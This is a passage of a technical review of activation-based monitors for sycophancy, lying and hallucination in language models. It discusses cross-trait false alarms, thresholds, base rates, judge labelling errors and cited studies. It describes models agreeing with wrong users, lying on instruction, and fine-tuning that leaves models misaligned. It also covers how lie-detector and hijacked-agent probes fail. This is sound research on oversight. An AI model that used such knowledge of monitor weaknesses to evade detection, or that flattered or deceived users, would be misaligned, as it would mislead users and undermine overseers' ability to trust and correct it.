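Pandey also removed the entire sycophancy direction from the residual stream. In Gemma-2-27B, this raised agreement with wrong users from 10.5% to 100%. The direction makes more sense as a signal that the user's claim is wrong, which the model needs in order to disagree, than as a tendency to please, because removing a tendency to please should have reduced agreement.

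Pandey's sycophancy direction is the average activation after a user's wrong claim minus the average after a correct one, taken before the model replies, so it does not depend on whether the model goes on to agree. Gemma-2-2B agreed with wrong users only 28% of the time, so most of its "sycophantic" examples presumably led to a correction. The lying direction contrasts false statements with true ones in the same way. A monitor based on either direction could go off whenever a user is wrong, even if the model is about to correct them, which would be a false alarm for both traits.

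The signal supports Pandey's claim that models can notice an error and agree anyway. Qwen3-8B is the clearest case, since it agreed with every wrong user. A classifier trained to distinguish its activations for wrong and correct users could also distinguish false statements from true ones, with an AUROC of 0.85, so the activations contained information about correctness that the model's answers did not reflect.

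Pandey reports the cosine between the two directions at a late layer in each of six models. The threshold in the table below is the value that only 5% of cosines exceeded when the labels were randomly shuffled. The last column shows how well a classifier trained on sycophancy prompts detected false statements, where Pandey tested this.

| Model | Cosine | Threshold from shuffled labels | AUROC on false statements |
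|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.728 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.664 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.593 | 0.44 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.519 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Phi-4 | 0.469 | 0.38 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.437 | 0.38 | – |

All six cosines are above their thresholds, but Llama-3.1-8B's is only just above. The thresholds are high because activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and even a meaningless difference in means tends to lie along the high-variance directions. A high cosine also doesn't guarantee that a classifier will transfer. Of the three models with both a cosine and an AUROC, the one with the highest cosine has the lowest AUROC. Pandey considers the signal a research tool and estimates that a deployed monitor would need an AUROC of about 0.9 with few false positives.

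Some of the overlap between sycophancy and lying may exist only because both tasks involve evaluating something. Pandey used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features, on Llama-3.1-8B. Of the 100 most important features for each task, sycophancy and lying shared 41, while lying and a task about the sentiment of film reviews shared 32.

Training a model to be less sycophantic does not seem to remove the signal. Llama-3.3-70B has the same base weights as Llama-3.1-70B but newer post-training, and it agrees with wrong users 3.5% of the time instead of 39%. Yet 51 of its top 72 heads are still shared, compared with 57 in the older model. A monitor that relied on this signal might keep raising alarms after the behaviour had mostly gone.

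### Several kinds of sycophancy

Sycophancy is less closely linked to lying when there is no fact to be wrong about. Pandey also used contested opinions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Many of the same heads were important, but the direction for agreeing with an opinion was nearly orthogonal to the one for factual error, with cosines below 0.14 in absolute value. A monitor for lying could easily miss this kind of sycophancy, which would not be an error, since the model has not misstated a fact.

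Vennemeyer and colleagues distinguish sycophantic agreement from sycophantic praise and from genuine agreement. If a user claims that 18 − 12 = 5, and the model calls them brilliant and confirms the answer, the response contains both sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise. If the user claims the answer is 6 and the model agrees, the agreement is genuine.

In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine of about 0.99 in the early layers, but only about 0.07 by layer 25. The praise direction stayed nearly orthogonal to both, with cosines below 0.2. Steering supported this separation, since adding the sycophantic-agreement direction changed the rate of sycophantic agreement by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, but changed the rates of genuine agreement and praise by at most 1.0 point. On a harder set of questions about common misconceptions,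 the effect on the target behaviour was still at least 4.5 times the largest effect on either of the others.

This fits with Pandey's results better than the two titles suggest. Both kinds of agreement repeat the user's claim and differ only in whether it is true. The error signal that Pandey found could well be what separates them in the middle layers. The choice of layer therefore matters for a monitor, because one that uses an early layer may flag a model for agreeing with a user who is right.

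If a response flatters the user but gets the arithmetic right, a sycophancy alarm would be correct and a lying alarm would probably be false. The lying alarm is harder to judge because the praise itself could be insincere. Vennemeyer and colleagues don't distinguish sincere praise from insincere praise, and it is unclear what a sincere compliment from a language model would be.

Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, split agreement further, into factual and opinion sycophancy. In each conversation, the assistant corrects a false claim or takes a neutral position on an opinion, and then the user pushes back. They trained classifiers on whether the model gave in.

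| Model | Classifier trained on | AUROC on factual cases | AUROC on opinion cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Factual | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Opinion | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Factual | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinion | 0.70 | 0.92 |

When a classifier trained on one kind of sycophancy is tested on the other, its score drops by 0.06 to 0.07 in Gemma and by 0.22 to 0.30 in Llama. This is consistent with the cosine similarity between the two steering vectors, which is +0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. But a classifier trained on a mixture of both kinds scored 0.92 on each in Llama, so one monitor can cover two kinds of sycophancy even if their directions are not similar.

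The Gemma result seems to contradict Pandey's finding that opinion and factual directions are orthogonal, but the two studies used different models and different measurements. Pandey took activations before the reply and contrasted wrong claims with correct ones. Baez and colleagues took them after the reply and contrasted giving in with standing firm, which can look much the same whether the subject is a fact or an opinion. Both Pandey and Baez and colleagues call their direction sycophancy, but monitors built from the two directions would probably make different mistakes.

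Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divide sycophancy by motive. They gave Gemma-2-9B 948 social situations and asked it to play someone who agrees out of warmth, someone who wants approval, or someone who fears conflict. They calculated how far each role shifted the model's activations from those for a neutral character in the same situation. The average shifts for the three motives had pairwise cosine similarities of 0.63 to 0.87. About 40% of the variance in the shifts lay in dimensions that the three motives share almost exactly, and the motives differed mainly in the rest.

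A clustering algorithm applied to the activations separated the motives perfectly, whereas a language model given only the responses picked the right character from five options 57.8% of the time. The perfect separation is less impressive because each prompt described the character. Jain and colleagues also tried situations without such descriptions, and a classifier still scored 96.7%. They acknowledge that it may be detecting regularities in the wording of the situations rather than anything like a motive.

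In one of the situations, a doctor praises a patient who has private doubts about her treatment. The three sycophantic characters thank the doctor and keep the doubts to themselves. This is sycophancy by omission, which doesn't require a false statement. If a monitor for lying went off here, the alarm would be correct only if the operator counts deliberate silence as a lie.

### Whether hallucination belongs with the other two

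Under the belief-based definitions, hallucination differs from sycophancy and lying because the model has no known answer to contradict. *Representations in Motion* tests whether this difference is visible in activations, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. It computes the direction from false statements to true ones, once for honest answers and once for answers under an instruction to lie. The two directions are almost parallel in early layers, then at right angles, and nearly opposite by the later layers. The paper interprets this as the model first retrieving the truth and then reversing it.

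Instructions to agree with a mistaken user produced a similar rotation, but so did a harmless task in which the model described a table from the opposite seat. Rotation alone is therefore not a sign of dishonesty. For hallucination, the paper compares questions the model got right at least eight times out of ten with questions it got wrong at least that often. In the second group, true and false statements were harder to separate and formed curves instead of two clear clusters.

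The statistical test gives less clear results. The researchers measured the size of the rotation as the largest drop in cosine between an early and a late layer, then compared it with the drops they got after shuffling the true and false labels.

| Behaviour | Average rotation (maximum 2) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | 1.447 | below 0.0001 |
| Sycophancy | 1.162 | 0.632 |
| Hallucination | 0.881 | 0.0003 |

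The sycophancy rotation was no larger than shuffled labels typically produce, while hallucination, the negative control, passed this shuffled-label test. The test therefore does not support grouping sycophancy with lying. The evidence for that grouping is the similar pattern across about 100 sycophancy prompts.

The second group of questions also probably does not capture making things up. A model that guessed at random on true-or-false questions would get eight or more out of ten wrong only 5.5% of the time, so many of the wrong answers in this group probably reflect a firm but mistaken belief. Repeating a misconception is not lying, and a monitor for lying should not flag those answers.

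The standard hallucination direction comes from fabrication on request. A model told to make up an answer may well represent that it is guessing while presenting the guess as fact. That is close to lying, so an overlap between a lying monitor and this kind of hallucination would be less surprising, and some of the alarms might be correct.

### The labels a test needs

To label each response separately for sycophancy, lying and hallucination, a test needs to record:

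- what the model believes about each claim in the response, based on repeated neutral questions in a fresh conversation
- what the user claimed or wanted to hear, and whether the response goes along with it
- whether the response contains praise, as a separate label from agreement
- which specific details the model made up, meaning those that change when it answers the same question again
- whether the answer changes when the user's opinion is reversed, or when an instruction to deceive is taken out

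With these labels, a sycophancy alarm on an invented founding date is false if the user expressed no view and the response doesn't flatter or otherwise pander to them. A lying alarm on a sycophantic answer is false if the model shared the user's mistake. Questions that the model gets right about half the time are best left out, because there is no settled belief to compare the answer with.

Opinions are harder to assess because they have no correct answer. Baez and colleagues use the neutral position from the assistant's first turn as the reference point. But GPT-5-mini wrote that turn, so a model that abandons the position may not be contradicting its own beliefs.

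Labelling errors can also make correct detections look like false alarms. Baez and colleagues had GPT-5 label their conversations, and a human annotator agreed with 88 of the 100 labels they checked. If 50 of 1,000 responses labelled "not sycophantic" were in fact sycophantic, a perfect sycophancy monitor would flag all 50 and appear to have a false positive rate of 5%. A person should therefore read the flagged responses before counting them as false alarms.

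## How to measure whether a monitor is specific to its trait

A test of specificity needs responses that show one trait without the other. For sycophancy and hallucination, the test needs four groups: responses that show only sycophancy, only hallucination, both, or neither. Eight traits have 256 possible combinations, so a practical test would cover each trait alone, each pair, and none of the traits, which makes 37 groups.

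### Building the groups

Choosing prompts that invite one trait and leave little room for the other is an easy way to fill the groups, but the groups then also differ in subject. A request for feedback on a poem gives the model a chance to flatter but little reason to invent facts, while a question about an obscure town invites invented facts but little flattery. A monitor that responds to poems could then be mistaken for a specific detector of sycophancy.

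Using the same prompts in every group is safer. Suppose a user shares an essay about a small town and asks for feedback on it and for the town's founding date. The model can gush over the essay or assess it fairly, and it can invent a date or say that it doesn't know. The four combinations give a response for each group from one prompt.

Getting a model to write all four versions usually takes different system prompts, which can reveal the label. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had this problem with 8,916 responses. The false answers came from models playing characters such as a flat-earther and the true ones from the default assistant, so the system prompt alone predicted the label. To remove this cue, they put both kinds of answer after the same character prompt and recorded the activations again. Many of the eight probes they tested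 then failed. Persona researchers could do the same with a neutral prompt, although the activations would then come from text the model might not have written in that context.

Format can cause false alarms in the same way. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examined probes meant to detect whether a prompt comes from an evaluation or real use. The standard probes classified more than 94% of real-use prompts in benchmark format as evaluations. Probes trained on pairs that separated format from context did not show this error.

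A judge or a human then labels every response for every trait. These labels, rather than the prompt, determine which group a response belongs to, because a prompt written to produce only hallucination will sometimes produce flattery too.

### Fixing each threshold

The threshold has to come from responses outside the test set, since a threshold tuned on the test set will look better than it is. Even then, the false alarm rate on the test set may differ from the intended rate. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) built monitors to predict whether an AI agent would carry out malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. Two thresholds intended to give false alarms on 10% of cases gave 18.7% and 20.0% on the test set.

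Gao also gives the smallest number of negatives that can support a threshold. To be 1 − δ confident that the false positive rate is at most α, an operator needs *m* independent negatives, where

$$m \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

Showing with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is at most 5% takes at least 59 independent cases without the trait, and showing that it is at most 1% takes 299. With only 59, the threshold has to be set at the highest score among them, which may be too high to catch much. Multiple responses to the same question aren't independent, and the standard extraction recipe uses only 20 questions. If each question counts as one case, that is too few to support even the 5% limit.

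The operator also has to decide what counts as one opportunity for a false alarm. A monitor with a false positive rate of 5% per reply will raise at least one false alarm in about 40% of ten-reply conversations, assuming the replies are independent.

*The Geometry of Lies* sets its threshold so that 1% of answers to ordinary instructions trigger an alarm. A threshold set this way fixes the alarm rate on ordinary text but not on text that shows other traits.

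### Reading the cross-trait matrix

The cross-trait matrix has a row for each monitor and a column for each group of responses. Every cell gives the share of the group that sets off the monitor at its fixed threshold. The figures here are invented:

| Monitor | Sycophancy only | Hallucination only | Evil only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 90% | 20% | 3% | 2% |
| Hallucination | 35% | 85% | 6% | 2% |
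| Evil | 1% | 2% | 95% | 2% |

The diagonal holds the true positive rates. The other cells in the first three columns hold cross-trait false alarm rates, which should be no higher than the rate on neutral text in the last column. Here the sycophancy monitor flags hallucinations ten times as often as neutral text, so its alarms are not specific to sycophancy.

The matrix may not be symmetric. The cosine between two directions is the same in either order, but one trait may move activations further than the other, and the two monitors have different thresholds. If every monitor goes off on the same column, they may all be responding to something the traits share. It also helps to add a column for responses that show both traits, because a monitor can miss its trait when the two directions have a negative cosine.

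Lie-detection researchers build similar tables but want high values off the diagonal. In *The Geometry of Lies*, for example, those cells show how well a probe trained on one dataset of lies detects the lies in another. All the columns in that table represent the same property, whereas the columns of a cross-trait matrix represent different ones.

### Comparing the measures

An AUROC that compares sycophantic text with neutral or opposite-trait text doesn't measure whether a sycophancy monitor also flags hallucinations, because the calculation doesn't include the monitor's scores on hallucinated responses.

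Adding hallucinations to the negatives helps, but it can still miss the problem, as Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows with two simple scores. Let *T* be 1 when a text has the target property and 0 when it doesn't, and let *N* do the same for an unwanted property:

$$s_1 = T, \qquad s_2 = T + \alpha N, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1$$

Every text with the target scores at least 1 on *s₂*, and every text without it scores at most α. Both scores therefore have an AUROC of 1, but only *s₂* rises with *N* when *T* is fixed. If α is 0.6 and the operator sets the threshold at 0.5, halfway between the scores of neutral texts and texts with only the target, every text with only the unwanted property sets off a false alarm.

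The false positive rate on responses that show only trait B measures this directly, but it depends on the threshold. The AUROC of A-only against B-only responses does not. A partial correlation measures how closely trait A's score *s* follows trait A's label once the label for trait B is held fixed:

$$r_{sA\cdot B} = \frac{r_{sA} - r_{sB}\,r_{AB}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{sB}^2)(1-r_{AB}^2)}}$$

Each *r* on the right is an ordinary correlation between the two quantities in its subscript. Three invented monitors for trait A illustrate how the measures differ. Each is tested on equal numbers of examples with trait A only, trait B only, both traits and neither. Each score has noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 2. The specific monitor's score rises by 4 when trait A is present. The leaky monitor's score rises by 4 for trait A and by 2 for trait B. The useless monitor's score is unaffected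 by trait A and falls by 4 when trait B is present.

| Measure | Specific | Leaky | Useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms on A-only responses | 97.7% | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Alarms on B-only responses | 2.3% | 50% | under 0.01% |
| AUROC, A-only against neither | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.5 |
| AUROC, A-only against B-only | 0.998 | 0.92 | 0.998 |
| Partial correlation with A, given B | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Partial correlation with B, given A | 0 | 0.71 | −0.89 |

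The useless monitor has a nearly perfect AUROC for A-only against B-only. Klein uses this measure and warns that the AUROC can be high just because the score falls when the unwanted property is present.

To find a leak, one has to correlate the monitor's score with B's label while holding A's fixed. Klein's version uses AUROC to measure how well the score detects the unwanted property among texts with the same target label. The partial correlation with the monitor's own trait misses the leak because it holds B fixed, but it can show that a monitor is tracking the wrong trait. If a supposed sycophancy score really follows hallucination, it will correlate with sycophancy wherever the two traits tend to occur together, but the partial correlation will fall to zero with hallucination held fixed.

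No single row of the table is enough to measure specificity. For a deployed monitor, reporting both alarm rates is probably best, since an operator can work out the number of alarms from them.

The AUROC of A-only against B-only can still reveal a serious failure. Klein trained toxicity probes on comments where toxicity and a mention of Muslims or LGBTQ people were either both present or both absent 90% of the time. The most accurate of these probes scored below 0.5 on this measure, which means they tended to rank harmless comments about those groups above toxic comments that mentioned neither.

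### Base rates

Suppose a sycophancy monitor processes 10,000 responses. The numbers are again invented.

| Group | Responses | Share flagged | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| Hallucination only | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Neither | 8,900 | 2% | 178 |

The monitor has a pooled false positive rate of only 3.8% (378 false alarms on 9,900 non-sycophantic responses), but just 90 of its 468 alarms, or 19%, are correct. Hallucinations make up about a tenth of the negatives but cause more than half of the false alarms. If the monitor flagged them no more often than neutral text, 31% of its alarms would be correct. Most of the remaining problem is that sycophancy is rare, which better specificity can't change.

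The share of alarms that are correct is the monitor's precision:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi_A\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi_A\,\mathrm{TPR} + \sum_g \pi_g\,\mathrm{FPR}_g}$$

Here π_A is the share of responses that show trait A, and each *g* is a group of responses without it. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) gives the version with a single group of negatives and notes that true and false positive rates carry over from one pool of data to another, while precision does not. With several groups, the pooled false positive rate does not carry over either. If 3,000 of the responses were hallucinations instead of 1,000, the same monitor would have a pooled false positive rate of 7.5%, and only 11% of its alarms would be correct.

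*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same effect in real data. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, and it flagged hard negatives more often than benign ones. When 2% of cases were attacks, its precision was 11.7% if all the negatives were benign, 7.6% if 27% were hard, and 3.9% if all were hard. A report of a persona monitor's precision therefore needs to state how many negatives show each of the other traits.

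### Discriminant validity

Psychologists faced this problem earlier with questionnaires. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits by several methods and comparing the correlations. A measure has discriminant validity if it tracks its own trait more closely than it tracks other traits.

Suppose a researcher scores sycophancy and hallucination both by projection and by a judge. Campbell and Fiske's criteria would then require that:

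1. the two sycophancy scores correlate with each other
2. they correlate more strongly than the sycophancy projection does with the judge's hallucination score
3. they also correlate more strongly than the two projections do with each other

The third criterion will probably be the hardest for persona directions to meet. Projections onto two directions come from the same model and usually use the same prompt template, so they may correlate for reasons unrelated to either trait.

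*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied the criteria to personality scores for simulated users, using text instead of activations. Of 360 tests, 99% met the first criterion, 79% the second and 71% the third, but 68% met all three. So in nearly a third of the tests, two measures of the same trait agreed but at least one comparison with other traits failed. Respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every test. Creative imagination and intellectual curiosity were among the weakest, which is unsurprising because the traits are so similar.

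*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), an earlier study, gave personality questionnaires to language models. It required the correlation between two measures of the same trait to exceed their correlations with other traits by more than 0.40 on average. This standard is easy to apply, but an average can hide one pair of traits that the measure confuses.

*Artificial Impressions* (2025) applied the idea to activations by comparing the predictions of a warmth probe and a competence probe on real users' messages. A low correlation between two probes suggests that they are specific to their traits, but a high one is ambiguous without separate labels because some messages may convey both traits.

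Klein goes further by editing the text so that only the unwanted property changes. The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with pairs of properties such as opinions of the service and of the food in restaurant reviews. The sensitivity to an edit is

$$\mathrm{CF}_N = \frac{\text{average change in score when only } N \text{ changes}}{\text{average difference in score between the two values of } T}$$

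Klein trained probes to detect a reviewer's opinion of the service, using reviews in which the opinions of the food and the service agreed 90% of the time. A probe's sensitivity to food measures how much its service score shifts when the comments about the food are rewritten. A value of 0 means that the edits cause no net shift, and 1 means that they shift the score as much as a change in the opinion of the service would. In Qwen, sensitivity to food ranged from 0.54 to 0.83 among probes with statistically equivalent AUROCs.

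More accurate probes were not reliably more specific: across the four pairs of properties, the rank correlation between AUROC and sensitivity to the other property ranged from −0.61 to +0.38. Removing the correlation between the two properties in the training data eliminated most of the systematic effect, which supports building persona directions from responses where the traits vary independently. Some sensitivity remained for the restaurant reviews, where the food and service directions had cosine similarities of 0.65 to 0.83.

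These probes detect properties of the text a model reads rather than traits it shows, but the same test should work for persona monitors. For example, one could replace an invented founding date with the correct one, change nothing else, and see whether the sycophancy score changes.

### Controls

An off-diagonal false alarm rate of 20% is hard to interpret without knowing what an arbitrary direction would give. *The Geometry of Lies* compares each direction with 1,000 random ones and takes the range containing the middle 95% of their AUROCs. On one dataset, this range reached 0.926, so an AUROC of 0.9 would have been no evidence that a direction detects lies. Nearly every lie in that dataset was a denial of knowledge, and checking whether a reply was a denial gave an AUROC of 0.916.

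Random directions are a weak control in one respect, because they aren't derived from personas. The paper therefore also includes directions built from randomly chosen roles with the same pipeline. Adding ten purpose-made roles to an existing set had raised the average AUROC of the set's persona direction by 0.101. But adding ten randomly chosen roles raised it by as much about one time in six, so the improvement may have had little to do with the content of the purpose-made roles.

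Researchers can also compare the monitor with directions built from shuffled labels, which Pandey used to set thresholds for cosines. They shuffle the labels that mark which responses show the trait, rebuild the direction, and repeat this many times. These directions are often a stricter comparison than random ones because they tend to lie along the dimensions in which activations vary most.

Matching the texts controls for style and length. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues compared each false dataset with a true version in the same format, so that the effect of the framing would cancel out. *The Geometry of Lies* uses the strictest match, comparing lies and honest answers that consist of the same sentence, although they still answer different questions. Klein adds placebo edits, which replace neutral words with synonyms. These typically changed scores by 1% to 6% of the difference between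 the two target classes, so larger changes are unlikely to come from small differences in wording alone.

A tougher test reverses the usual link between the trait and a suspected confounder. von Klinski and colleagues did this for truth and obedience. In one example, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the model gives either the right answer in round brackets or a wrong answer in square ones. A probe that tracks obedience instead of truth will score the wrong answer higher. They built two more tests of this kind, with the likelihood of the model giving an answer and the beliefs of a character it is playing as the confounders. All eight existing probes failed at least one of the three tests.

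### The polylogue study

Herrmann and colleagues used two such controls, label frequencies and random directions, on their eight problem-solving personas. They recorded how the eight scores changed while four models answered 2,660 multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects, and they call this changing set of scores a "polylogue".

In the first experiment, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct assigned each paragraph of a model's reasoning to one persona, such as planner or verifier. Herrmann and colleagues whitened the persona scores, a linear transformation that makes them uncorrelated and equal in variance, and ranked the personas by their average score over the paragraph. The reciprocal rank is 1 if the labelled persona comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. A random order of eight personas gives an average of

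$$\frac{1}{8}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \cdots + \frac{1}{8}\right) \approx 0.34$$

The frequency baseline ignores the activations and always ranks the personas from the most common label to the least common.

| Model | Persona scores | Label frequency | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 0.54 | 0.49 | +0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.51 | 0.50 | +0.01 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 0.47 | 0.51 | −0.04 |
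| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.35 | 0.59 | −0.24 |

In three of the four models, the persona scores do reasonably well compared with the 0.34 for a random order. Compared with label frequency, they do slightly better in two models and worse in the other two. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that the scores agree only weakly with the text.

The frequency baseline is somewhat unfair to the scores. It predicts from persona frequency alone, while whitening subtracts each score's average and so removes any advantage for common personas. A better test would measure whether adding the scores to label frequency improves prediction. Giving each paragraph only one label also puts the scores at a disadvantage, since a paragraph can include planning, solving and checking. The near-chance result in Qwen may be due to the choice of layer. The researchers chose each model's layer by steering with a different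 set of personas, and for Qwen this selected layer 0, at the start of the model.

The second experiment used logistic regressions to predict whether answers were correct from the persona scores, scores along eight random directions, or a 128-number summary of the activation at the last token. In Phi-4-reasoning, the AUROC was 0.87 with the persona directions, 0.84 with the random ones and 0.85 with the summary. In the DeepSeek model, the figures were 0.81, 0.78 and 0.84. Because these gaps are small, Herrmann and colleagues do not attribute the predictions to the personas' meaning.

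But they drew the eight random directions only once, so it is unclear how much another draw would have changed the result. Repeating the draw many times, as *The Geometry of Lies* does, would show whether a gap of 0.03 is unusual. Neither experiment measures false alarms at a threshold, but both show that a persona score can look informative until it is compared with a suitable baseline.

### Errors in the judge's labels

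All the measures depend on labels, which usually come from a language model. The most worrying error is a halo effect, where a bad rating on one trait affects the rating on another. For example, a labeling model that detects an invented date might also label the response sycophantic.

Errors of this kind can make a monitor look better than it is. In the example with 10,000 responses, suppose the judge wrongly labels 100 of the 1,000 hallucinations as sycophantic, and the monitor flags all 100. The apparent precision rises from 19% to 41%, and the apparent false alarm rate on hallucinations falls from 20% to 11%. The judge and the monitor could easily make the same mistakes, because researchers often use the same type of judge to select the responses from which they build the direction.

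Labelling one trait at a time should help. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a judge's verdict on one criterion for the same response can change with the other criteria it assesses at the same time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate judgements as its main method for a similar reason. We don't yet know whether language models show a stronger halo effect than people. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found signs of a stronger effect in models when comparing different scoring schemes, but no credible excess when people and models used the same scheme. The audit also found that all five model version changes it examined altered how harshly a judge scored, so a test should use one version throughout.

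The usual checks on persona judges aren't designed to find cross-trait errors. Zeng and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b to score 53 traits, and compared it with GPT-4.1-mini on evil, hallucination and sycophancy. The two judges' average scores followed similar curves as the steering strength increased. But the judges could still have disagreed on individual labels, and both could have had a halo effect, where the presence of one trait influences the score for another.

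Klein compared judges with human labels one text at a time. When judging whether an edit had changed a reviewer's opinion of the food or service, gpt-oss-120b agreed with the human majority 92% of the time, about as often as an individual human did, and Qwen3-32B agreed 77% to 84% of the time. Klein also planted known errors in edits that two judges had already accepted. Both judges together missed at most 10% of the reversed opinions, but gpt-oss-120b alone missed 58% to 68% of the edits that made an opinion stronger or weaker.

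Planted changes would also directly test for a halo effect. A researcher could add an invented date to a response without flattery and see whether the judge's sycophancy label changes, then add flattery to an accurate response and see whether the hallucination label changes.

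## What cross-trait tests of persona directions have found

Few researchers have used the direction for one trait to score text that shows another. In the most informative study, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues asked whether persona directions can identify harmful training data before a model is trained on it. Their directions passed the usual held-out test perfectly, but several of the scores on new data are hard to reconcile with the traits the directions are named after.

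### Eight directions and twenty sets of wrong answers

The eight directions are for evil, callousness, manipulativeness, machiavellianism (scheming for one's own advantage), dishonesty, overconfidence, hallucination and sycophancy. The data contained nothing openly malicious. The first experiment used wrong answers to ordinary questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues had a model write a wrong answer to each question and then rewrite it three times, making it worse each time. GPT-4.1-mini rated how wrong each version was, and they used the ratings to sort the answers into five sets per subject. An answer in the mildest trivia set places the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and one in the worst set has it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on each set. For the mathematics sets, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated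 questions rose from 4% after training on the mildest set to over 60% after training on the worst.

The fine-tuned models were also tested on 50 neutral questions. Their scores for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism shifted most from the original model's, and the shifts were larger when the training answers were more wrong. These shifts could well be correct detections, since the models did behave badly elsewhere.

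The same three scores also rose with wrongness in the training data itself, as scored by Qwen2.5-7B before it was trained on that data. Here the rise in the machiavellianism score is harder to justify, because someone who says the Eiffel Tower is in London is wrong, and perhaps lying, but not obviously scheming. The machiavellianism direction seems to respond to falsehood, or to something that accompanies it.

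### Why one threshold does not work

Within each subject, the rank correlation between a set's dishonesty score and its wrongness was between 0.70 and 1.00, with a median of 0.80. With only five sets per subject, a random ordering would reach 0.70 about 12% of the time. But four independent subjects would all reach it by chance only about once in 5,000 times, so the trend is probably real.

Across all twenty sets, the dishonesty score had a correlation of only 0.05 with the misalignment measured after training, compared with 0.55 for overconfidence and 0.78 for machiavellianism. Dishonesty was by far the worst predictor of the three, even though it is the most natural name for data full of false answers. Unlike the correlation with a median of 0.80, these correlations pool the four subjects and compare the scores with misalignment instead of with how wrong the answers were.

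Villegas-Suarez and colleagues point to the different baselines of the four subjects. In an invented example, the sports sets score from −2.0 (least wrong) to −0.5 (most wrong), and the trivia sets score from 0.5 to 2.0 in the same order. A threshold of 0 would flag every trivia set and no sports set, although the worst sports answers are far more wrong than the mildest trivia answers.

One remedy is to subtract the average score of correct answers in the same subject. This is easy for a training set on a single known subject, but a monitor on live traffic would first have to identify the subject of each response. Otherwise, its false alarm rate would depend on what users ask about.

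### One false fact, two versions

The second experiment changed one fact at a time, which is closer to how developers update a model's knowledge. One false claim was that Remain won Britain's 2016 referendum on EU membership. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues wrote 120 questions about each fact, including requests for advice or explanations and pub-quiz questions, and had a model answer them under two kinds of system prompt.

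- The *instructed* prompt tells the model to answer incorrectly, to base its answers on the false claim, and never to acknowledge that the claim is false.
- The *immersive* prompt describes a world in which Remain won and what followed from that, and tells the model that it knows this to be true.

They removed the system prompts before training, so the fine-tuned model saw only questions and answers. Each false dataset had a matched control written the same way but with the true fact.

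The instructed version misaligned the model more for all twelve facts on one set of test questions and for eleven on another, though for some facts the gap was tiny. Filters that read only the text did not help predict this. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, flagged at most 2.25% of any false dataset, and GPT-4o, used to judge harm, flagged at most 1.25%.

Both false datasets scored higher than their true controls along the persona directions for hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, with the largest increase for hallucination. But the two false datasets scored about the same as each other, so the directions seemed to detect that the data was false but not which version would do more damage.

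Hallucination may be the wrong name for what the direction detected. The researchers used only facts that the original model already believed, so its activations should represent "Remain won" as false. Asserting it is closer to lying than to making something up for lack of knowledge. If it is only lying, the rise in the hallucination score is the kind of response that would cause cross-trait false alarms. But answers about a Britain that never left the EU also need invented details, which might count as hallucination. The datasets do not label the two traits separately, so the result does not show how much of the rise was a mistake.

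The comparison doesn't give a false alarm rate either. It uses average scores over training data, with no alarm threshold for individual responses.

### The sycophancy result

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also compared the two false versions directly on seven of the facts, using 70 question templates common to both. Sycophancy was the only trait on which the instructed version scored clearly higher for every fact, by 0.24 to 0.56 standard deviations.

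| Direction | Instructed version compared with immersive |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Clearly higher on all seven facts |
| Dishonesty | Higher on all seven, clearly so on four |
| Manipulativeness | Higher on all seven, clearly so on three |
| Overconfidence, machiavellianism, hallucination | Little difference |
| Evil, callousness | Lower on three facts each |

The questions do not assume either version of events, so the user has usually expressed no view for the answer to flatter. A sycophancy alarm on these answers would therefore be false by the definition used so far. The researchers suspect that the direction picked up the compliant tone of the instructed answers. The result could still be seen as a success, because the more damaging data scored higher on the sycophancy direction every time.

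The design of the comparison makes this explanation more plausible. Let *F* be the average score of a false dataset and *T* that of its true control. Then

$$F_{\text{ins}} - F_{\text{imm}} = \big[(F_{\text{ins}} - T_{\text{ins}}) - (F_{\text{imm}} - T_{\text{imm}})\big] + (T_{\text{ins}} - T_{\text{imm}})$$

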